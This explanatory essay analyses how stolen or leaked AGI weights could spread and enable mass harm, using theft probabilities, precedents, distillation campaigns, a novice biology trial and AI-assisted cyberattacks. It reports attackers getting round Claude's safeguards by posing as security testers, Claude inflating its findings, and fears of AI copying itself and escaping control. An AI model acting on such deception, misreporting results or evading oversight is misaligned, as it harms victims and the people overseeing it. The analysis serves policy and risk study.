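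AI might also weaken encryption. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Newsit reports concern that spies are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and encrypted weights could be vulnerable to the same tactic. An AGI stolen this way could still help someone cause harm years later, even though it would be of little use to a rival trying to catch up.

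For now, AI probably helps a well-run developer protect its software more than its staff, suppliers or buildings. That could leave leading states with an advantage, since they are unusually good at attacking through all of these. Developers that do not use AI well to defend themselves would be more vulnerable to all attackers.

### The weakest-link arithmetic

The formula for many holders of AGI also applies to developers whose weights might be stolen. If *n* developers each have an independent probability *p* of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For four developers with a 10% risk each, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Over three years there are 12 chances for a loss, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

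| Developers | Yearly risk for each | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 99% |
| 8 | 10% | 57% | 92% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the yearly risk at any developer, and it would change as security improved or AGI became more tempting to steal.

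Developers also differ in how secure they are. Suppose three each have a 2% yearly risk of theft and the fourth has a 30% risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year is again about 34%, but almost all of it comes from the fourth developer. Making the other three perfectly secure would reduce the total only to 30%, while bringing the fourth down to 2% would reduce it to about 8%. A government that wanted to prevent any theft would therefore do better to help the least secure company than to perfect the others' security, if it could identify that company.

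The chance that at least one developer loses its weights changes if developers share chips, cloud services, software or contractors. Suppose a shared supplier has a 5% yearly chance of exposing all four developers, while each developer's total risk stays at 10%. If the remaining risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft falls from 34% to about 23%, because some thefts now happen together. But the chance that all four lose their weights in the same year rises from 0.01% to about 5%. If the supplier instead adds a 5% risk on top of each developer's existing 10%, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 38%.

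Uncertainty about *p* matters too. Suppose *p* is the same for all four developers and is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which still averages 10%. The chance of at least one loss in three years is then about 11% if *p* is 1% and 92% if it is 19%, or 52% on average. The higher value seems closer to the truth if developers are still near SL3 when they build AGI and a leading state makes stealing it a top priority. If only criminals make a serious attempt, the risk could be much lower at the best-protected companies, though perhaps not at the weakest.

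## How one loss becomes wide spread

If a leading state steals an AGI, two organisations then hold it, and neither has an obvious reason to give it to a third. The state wanted an advantage over everyone who lacks the system, and each new holder shrinks that advantage. Further copies could also expose the theft and the spy or software flaw that made it possible. A terrorist group that obtained a copy could use it against the state as easily as against anyone else.

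For one theft to lead to wide spread, the AGI must get beyond the thief despite these reasons for secrecy. Yudkowsky's French agency passed its copy to national companies, but a stolen AGI could also spread through a second theft, a sale, deliberate publication or a disloyal employee.

### How a stolen copy could travel further

To benefit much from a stolen AGI, a state needs engineers, a data centre and probably help from its own AI companies, and the next thief can attack whichever of these is least secure. If the original developer was at SL4 and the state gives a copy to a company at SL2, a crime syndicate may be able to steal a model that previously only a state could steal.

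The state can reduce this risk by sharing access to the system instead of copies of it. Allies could send their questions to a government data centre, as customers do with a commercial model, and the weights would never leave it. Companies that wanted to study and improve the system would need the weights, so they are a more likely source of leaks than allies.

Governments rarely need the money from selling weights, but criminals and corrupt officials might. Every buyer can make copies and become a competing seller, so the price should fall with each sale until people who could not afford the first copy can afford a later one.

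Criminals also make money by threatening to publish what they steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group, who leak or sell companies' data if they aren't paid. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider and put it on a public website to increase the pressure. A model with a trillion weights (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. AI developers presumably guard their weights better than this company guarded its records. But a gang that did get the weights might publish them after a failed extortion attempt, even if it didn't want anybody to use them for harm.

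Others might publish on purpose. A state losing the race might prefer everyone having AGI to only its rival having it, and an employee might believe that such a powerful technology should belong to everybody.

Publication spreads AGI much faster than private transfers do. If every holder passed a copy to one new holder each year, two holders would become about 1,000 in nine years. If the number of holders grew by 10% a year, reaching 1,000 would take 65 years. Once somebody publishes the weights, anyone with a gigabit internet connection can download a terabyte in a little over two hours. Suppose five organisations hold an AGI and each has an independent 5% chance per year of losing a copy to someone who publishes it. The chance of publication is then about 23% in the first year and 54% over three years.

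### Three precedents

The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, and nobody has publicly established how the group got it. A month later, attackers whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean used it in WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

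Another group had obtained related NSA tools earlier and kept them secret. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers whom researchers link to China had been using the tools since at least March 2016, against targets in a handful of places. This is much what we would expect from a state-linked group, given the reasons for secrecy. The tools became available to everyone only when somebody else published them.

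EternalBlue was a small program that ran on ordinary computers, whereas an AGI needs expensive hardware. A month before the leak, Microsoft had also issued a fix that protected everyone who installed it, but no single fix would protect against a leaked AGI, because it could look for new flaws. The two most destructive users of EternalBlue were states that had other weapons, so the case is poor evidence about what terrorists would do.

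The spread of nuclear technology from Pakistan began with a theft too. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. From about 1987, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It also supplied Libya with a bomb design. How much Pakistan's leaders knew about this is still disputed. If they knew little, then Pakistan failed to control Khan even though it wanted to keep the technology secret.

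More than ten years passed between Khan's theft and his network's first known sale, and all his known customers were governments. They needed factories and thousands of precisely made machines, and Libya never got most of its equipment working. Buyers of model weights would need only computers, so AGI could spread sooner and to smaller groups. The weights would also be harder to intercept because sending a file involves no physical cargo, whereas investigators helped to expose Khan by seizing a shipload of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003.

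The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the closest technical match to a leaked AGI. RAND counts it among the irreversible losses of model weights. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Within days, a programmer had a small version running on a laptop. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but this could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

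The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how quickly people adopt published weights, but weak evidence of how likely a well-guarded model is to reach the public. Meta had sent the weights to many outsiders, which a developer would be unlikely to do with an AGI it considered dangerous. LLaMA was also too weak to help cause a catastrophe.

### Open models a few months behind

No one needs to steal the best model if a developer publishes one nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score. By this measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released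 five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi is 148 to 159, so comparisons between individual models are rough.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at three months. Using a different index, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. But the best closed model at the time was well ahead of both, with a score of 60 against 51.

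The lag is longer for some of the abilities that matter most here. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, which may explain some of the difference. The private tests could also exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

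A lag of four to seven months is therefore a fair summary of 2026, but the lag has varied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek published a capable open "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, only four months after OpenAI introduced its first.

### Copying a model through its answers

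Open models may be so close behind partly because their developers learn from closed ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic identified the campaigns mainly by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of nearly identical requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

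OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved from collecting a model's reasoning to more elaborate methods that also include generating new training data, cleaning it and training models to prefer better answers.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies said distillation significantly reduced the time and money needed to train a leading model, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant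 amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025, so either the list or the dates must be wrong. China rejects the accusations, as Tom's Hardware reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The American companies also have a commercial interest in blaming their competitors' progress on copying. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). The evidence that large-scale copying took place is much stronger than the evidence of how many months it saved.

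The copied abilities can also spread widely, because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish many of their weights, and Anthropic expects copied models to lack most of the original's safeguards. A company that sells access to its models can't easily stop distillation. Blocking fraudulent accounts isn't enough because, according to Tom's Hardware, copiers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. If a developer kept its AGI for internal use, copiers would have nothing to distill.

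### Leaked know-how

Keeping an AGI off the market would not protect the insights behind it. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to obtain such insights, adding six to those in RAND's work on model weights. The six include getting employees to talk, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted considered several of the 44 feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these rely on the victim's carelessness.

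A company can keep its weights on a few central servers, but its researchers need insights for their daily work. A training method may exist as code on a laptop, on a slide and in the memories of the people who invented it. Limits on outgoing data could delay the theft of a two-terabyte weights file for months, but they can't stop the theft of an idea that fits in a few sentences.

The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At the highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody would work in more than one of the most secret areas. Staff would do none of this work at home, and some might live on site. Dividing the work conflicts with how AI research is done, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

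Some insights are useful even without a large company's chips and staff. Techniques that improve a finished model are often cheap, and a small team could apply them to an open-weight model. Leaks of this kind could therefore give dangerous abilities to people who could never train an AGI themselves.

Methods for using models also spread. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state group had used AI to carry out cyberattacks with little human help. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals, and much of the necessary software was free to download. Some attackers may have thought of the method independently, and Anthropic sees only those who use Claude and get caught. Even so, a method associated with a state became available to individuals in less than a year, without anyone stealing weights.

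### How much time a theft saves

If an open-weight model will soon match the stolen one, theft only makes the danger arrive earlier. Suppose an equally good open model comes out *L* months after the first AGI is completed, and somebody publishes a stolen copy of that AGI *d* months after its completion. The theft then gives the public access *L* − *d* months early, or makes no difference if *d* is larger than *L*.

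| Stolen copy published after | Open model after 4 months | Open model after 7 months | Open model after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months early | 6 months early | 23 months early |
| 3 months | 1 month early | 4 months early | 21 months early |
| 6 months | No difference | 1 month early | 18 months early |

If the lag stays as it was in 2026, even perfect security would delay wide access by only a few months. Those months could be valuable if governments used them to prepare, as Toner suggests. But a short lag weakens the case for preventing catastrophe by guarding weights, because AGI would spread widely even if nobody stole them.

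The lag could be much longer for AGI than for present models. Some companies that used to publish their best models have become more cautious or more commercial. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only as services, although both companies published the weights of earlier models. Governments might also ban the release of models that could help someone make biological weapons. Followers that rely on distillation would fall further behind if the leaders stopped selling access to their best systems.

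The lag could also be short. Followers could still get insights from talkative employees and use their own nearly human-level systems to speed up research. Open release also has powerful supporters. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit it, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

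Theft would do the most to widen access to AGI if developers kept it to themselves and open models fell years behind. But a stolen copy would also be most valuable then, so its holder would have the strongest reason not to share it. Theft would greatly widen access only if someone published the weights, which would be against most holders' interests. An extortionist, a disloyal employee or a state that is losing the race might do so.

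### What it costs to run a copy

A group that downloads a stolen AGI still needs computers to run it. The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size needs about one terabyte of memory on accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. NVIDIA's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes, so a server with the usual eight has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the parameters and leave some room for the text the model is working on.

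Cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for one such chip in 2025. At $3 per chip, a server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. The table applies this price to the budgets that RAND assigns to different attackers for a single operation.

| Budget | Attacker with that budget | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Amateur | One for 42 hours |
| $10,000 | Opportunistic professional | One for 17 days |
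| $1 million | Crime syndicate | Almost five for a year |
| $10 million | Leading state institution, standard operation | About 48 for a year |
| $1 billion | Top state, top-priority operation | About 4,800 for a year |

These figures could be too low or too high. An AGI with ten times as many parameters would need about ten times as many chips, and it might run for hours on a hard problem. But one server can usually handle dozens of requests at once, so a single copy could do the work of a small team. Criminals may also not pay for the computing. Anthropic described an attacker who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To run a stolen model for free, criminals would need access to someone else's hardware rather than a key, but the same people also break into cloud accounts.

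An attacker needs only one copy of the AGI for harms in which it mainly supplies expertise. It could advise someone trying to make a biological weapon, or search for flaws in one power company's software. The attacker's laboratory, materials and skill would then limit him more than his computing budget would.

Other harms need thousands of copies. A holder would have to run many copies as researchers, and give them chips for their experiments, to overtake the original developer. A government would also need a lot of hardware to monitor a whole population or hold persuasive conversations with millions of people at once. For now, only states and large companies can afford this, and they are easier to deter than a small group. But the single reckless holder Yudkowsky fears could end up with thousands of copies if the AGI can break into other people's computers and copy itself onto them without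 the holder's help.

The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls over time. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality, and four H200s could then hold the trillion-parameter model. Whoever holds the stolen AGI could also distil it into a smaller model, and newer chips do more work for the same money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on training costs that found the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If running costs fell at the same rate, one copy would cost about $74,000 a year after one year and $9,300 after three. A thousand copies, which cost $210 million a year at the start, would cost about $410,000 a year after six years, which a crime syndicate could afford.

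Controls on chips, such as those Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, would therefore work better against holders that run many copies than against those that run only a few. Inspectors have a good chance of noticing the 38,000 accelerators needed for 4,800 copies, but are much less likely to notice the eight needed for one.

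## Who would cause mass harm and how much AGI would help them

A cult or a criminal gang could afford the eight accelerators needed to run one copy of a stolen AGI. Very few such groups want to kill millions of people, and those that have tried lacked the skill. The wide spread of AGI could still be dangerous if an AGI without safeguards gave such groups that skill, or if a holder who meant no harm lost control of their AGI.

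### People who have wanted mass death

Most terrorists want something that depends on other people staying alive, such as independence for their region or a new government. *Who shapes global risk* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Émile Torres, in which pressing a button instantly kills everyone. Rebels fighting a dictatorship would not press it, because it would kill the people they hoped to free. Torres counts only those who would press it as apocalyptic.

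The button is too strict a test for the argument about AGI, since killing a tenth of humanity would also be a catastrophe. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. A group could have one of these aims and reject the others. For example, a religious sect that expects its members to survive the end of the world does not want human extinction.

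The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* lists three beliefs that could lead people to want human extinction: that a holy apocalypse is coming and people must help bring it about, that humans are a plague on the natural world, and that ending all life would end all suffering. The second belief inspired RISE, a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s that planned to spread disease. Some of its recruits informed the police before it could do anything.

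Attempts to cause mass harm are rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks. Terrorists strongly prefer guns and bombs, which have usually killed more people. The low number may mean that hardly anyone wants mass death, or that some people want it but realize they would fail. AGI would make little difference in the first case but could make a large difference in the second.

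### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest biological weapons programme of any known non-state group, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would help to avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

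Its violence also grew in stages. In 1988 the leaders secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident. They then killed a member who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer, his wife and their baby. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out most of the crimes, and each crime made it harder for them to back out.

Aum had far more money than most terrorist groups. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that one leader put the group's net worth at about $1.5 billion, and that it probably had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide. It earned money from donations, expensive courses, restaurants, a computer shop, illegal drugs and extortion. It spent some of this money on far-fetched projects. Members searched Nikola Tesla's papers for a way to build an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. In 1993 Asahara took 16 doctors and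 nurses to Zaire, supposedly to treat patients but really to look for the Ebola virus.

Aum's biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone. The cult produced perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain a deadly toxin, and sprayed it near parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and showed no signs of illness. The cult later tried to spread anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but it seems never to have had a strain that could make people ill.

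Aum Shinrikyo had more success with the nerve agent sarin. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* puts the death toll at eight in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, where 6,226 people reported injuries. These 21 deaths fall far short of a catastrophe as defined in this argument, since even a million deaths would be almost 50,000 times as many.

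The police did little to hold Aum back for most of this time. In 1993, when neighbours complained of a foul smell from its Tokyo headquarters, officials asked to inspect the building, but members refused to let them in. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, the authorities already suspected the cult of abducting people but lacked strong evidence. Officials took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The police did matter at the end, because Aum rushed the subway attack after learning of an imminent police raid. Its large sarin plant was out of service at the time, after an accident the previous summer.

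The cult mainly lacked skill. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought a trained chemist making a chemical weapon could get much further by following a recipe. Aum was good at attracting young scientists, but Olson notes that it recruited few biologists and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers.

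Bleek doubts that solving any one of these problems would have been enough for Aum to succeed, because it would still have faced others. He also thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the work, so a more careful group might do better. Aum kept trying for about five years, failing with one agent, switching to another, and then returning to the first.

This is a single, odd case. But it is worrying for anyone who thinks AGI will soon be easy to get, because Aum already had the money, time, buildings and wish to kill, and mainly lacked expert knowledge.

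### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed by people with a cause, extortionists, people with delusions, or people who just wanted to see what would happen. He argues that among billions of people, some would take almost any action, however cruel or self-defeating. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

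How many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe depends on the weapon. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a germ in that time that would kill billions, he expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years, because one success would be enough. He names Aum and Al-Qaeda as groups that would probably have tried.

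Bostrom regards it as an open question whether such a technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it doesn't. He counts an outcome as devastation only if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or halves the world economy for more than ten years. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people, so a technology could fall well short of his standard and still allow a catastrophe that kills millions.

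The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying on stronger government is also dangerous. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts much of Bostrom's argument but objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group about which nothing can be done, since people join and leave it. He suggests that totalitarian rule and ideology turn many of its members against humanity, so resisting totalitarianism would shrink the group. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The example makes the idea plausible but isn't evidence of how large the effect is.

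A more practical reply is that few people want mass death, and few of those are competent enough to cause it. This holds as long as both fractions stay small. Suppose that one in ten million adults wants mass death, which is 600 people among six billion adults. If one in 1,000 of them also has the skill, money and patience to succeed, the expected number of dangerous people is 0.6. If AGI raised that second fraction to one in ten, the expected number would rise to 60, even if the number of people who want mass death stayed the same.

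Nobody knows the first fraction either. Some evidence comes from jobs that already give people the power to kill. Any airline pilot could crash a full aircraft, and a few have done so on purpose, including the Germanwings co-pilot who killed all 150 people on board in 2015. Such cases are very rare, which is reassuring, but airlines screen their pilots, and nobody would screen the people who downloaded a published AGI. A suicidal pilot also may not want millions of people dead, so we can't directly estimate how many people would use weapons of mass destruction from how many pilots crash on purpose.

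### Whether AGI would supply the missing skill

Few people have both the skill to cause mass death and the wish to do so. Becoming a good microbiologist takes years, during which a student acquires colleagues, a salary and other things to lose. A strange project in a shared laboratory is also likely to attract attention. Someone who lacks the skill can recruit people who have it, but then has to trust them. Just before the subway attack, an Aum member assigned to help release a toxin at a station chose not to load the sprayers.

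An AGI without safeguards would remove much of this protection. It could explain, plan and correct mistakes as well as a skilled professional, and it would have no career to protect. If it reliably obeyed its holder, it would not back out. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the example of Aum, and argue that a similar group with AI's help could do far more damage. They point out that some models without biological safeguards already outperform experts on several virology tests.

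An adviser can't supply everything an attacker needs, though. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on ways that AI could turn out badly, argues that someone planning a biological, chemical or nuclear attack also has to get materials, make the weapon and deliver it without being caught. The essay gives this as one reason such attacks are very rare while cyberattacks are constant. It makes a partial exception for biology, where more people could get what they need and knowledge is a larger part of the difficulty. A contagious disease is also one of the few weapons with which a small group could kill millions.

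Handling living organisms takes practice as well as knowledge. An AGI could perhaps watch someone through a camera and tell him what he was doing wrong, as a supervisor would. It could also help him hire people who did not know what the work was for, though any of them might become suspicious. One large experiment provides some evidence of how much this would help.

### A laboratory trial with novices

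For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

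For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants used a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI. The main measure was how many of them completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
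|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, a gap too small to be evidence that AI made anyone worse. The trial also can't show that AI had no effect, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The uncertainty range runs from AI users being a quarter as likely to succeed as the others to being 2.6 times as likely.

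Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks. They combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

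The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a procedure looks like when it is done correctly. The models often gave wrong answers when they had to work with genetic sequences, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. People who used AI more did not do better. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think less of its help, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

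An amateur's real chance of making a biological weapon is lower than the study's 5.2%. The participants did simplified tasks separately, in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and carry out the whole process himself without being noticed.

But the trial may also understate what determined people could do. It allowed participants 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, and they could not work in teams or study at home. Aum, by contrast, had several scientists and about five years to work.

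The greatest difference is in the AI models. Those in the trial made mistakes with sequences that a human specialist would catch, so they were not AGI, and developers have released much better models since. By definition, an AGI would make few such mistakes. It would not give a novice manual skill, but the trial suggests that lacking this skill was only part of the problem, since beginners did best at the task that most needed practical care. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

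### What developers' warnings add

AI developers test their models for dangerous biological knowledge and tighten their safeguards when a model passes a threshold. Bengio notes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that in September 2024 OpenAI's o1 became the company's first model to move from "low" to "medium" risk for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

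Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon, though it had not shown this to be true.

The novices in the trial used Claude Opus 4, and from August they could also use GPT-5, which OpenAI had likewise put in its "High" category. The companies were worried about models like these, but the models did not clearly help beginners finish the work. The companies may still have been right to be cautious, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. But a company's announcement that a model has reached a threshold is weak evidence that amateurs can now make weapons. It mostly shows that the written tests have become too easy to give reassurance.

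The thresholds also do nothing about a stolen copy, because they only trigger safeguards. The essay on how AI could go wrong describes refusals to answer questions about such weapons as a way to "buy time", even when the model hasn't been stolen.

### What AI can already do in cyberattacks

The evidence that AI can do an attacker's work is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, which still require someone to do the lab work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few important decisions in each operation.

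The attackers got this help from Claude despite its safeguards, partly by falsely telling it that it was doing legitimate security testing. They would not have needed to deceive a stolen copy. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

The campaign shows that AI can replace much skilled labour. It provides less evidence about whether AI can turn a beginner into a capable attacker, because the people running it were already skilled and had built their own software around the model. Almost all the public details come from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone to check its account.

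The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides more independent evidence. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking full control required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had by then decided not to release Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead offered it to selected organisations that could use it for defence.

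The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The test therefore shows what a model might do to a small and badly defended company, but not how it would do against a well-defended one. Even so, an AI that completes 32 steps without help needs much less from its user than one that only gives advice. With an AGI of this kind, the damage a person could do on a computer would hardly depend on his skill.

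It is unclear whether an attacker could cause a catastrophe with a cyberattack. Cyberattacks have cost billions of dollars, but none has killed nearly as many people as a pandemic. To kill millions, an attacker would probably have to shut down power or water across a large region for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could let individuals attempt attacks on infrastructure that only governments can carry out today.

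AI already helps most with cyberattacks, which are probably not the kind of attack that could kill the most people. Biological attacks could do far more harm, but the measured help with them is small and comes from models that are now out of date. These findings don't settle what AGI would do, but they suggest that criminals will get effective help with cyberattacks well before a lone amateur gets effective help with a biological virus.

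### Reckless use

Reckless users could cause mass harm without wanting to hurt anyone. Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, thinks people under pressure from a military or commercial race could carelessly let an AI escape human control. He adds that others might do it deliberately, because some groups openly want superintelligence to replace humanity. Those groups count as malicious users, though they would rely on the AGI itself to do the harm.

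People like Asahara are rare, but governments could also risk mass harm, because fear of a rival is an ordinary motive. Bostrom illustrates this with the first atomic bomb. Some of the scientists who built it worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance of ending all life, and that they needed ten more years of study to be certain. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

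Calculations can be wrong, too. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT, and eight million at most. It released 15 million because the scientists had overlooked part of the reaction.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%. Officials could do so without being unusually reckless. Suppose a government thinks that running its stolen AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that holding back carries a 40% risk of defeat by a rival. It will run the system if it considers the catastrophe less than four times as bad as defeat.

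The objection that few people want to cause mass harm therefore doesn't apply to reckless use, but the danger from reckless use still depends on AGI being hard to control. Hendrycks and his co-authors think people will very probably lose control of AI systems if they let the systems improve one another at full speed with today's safeguards.

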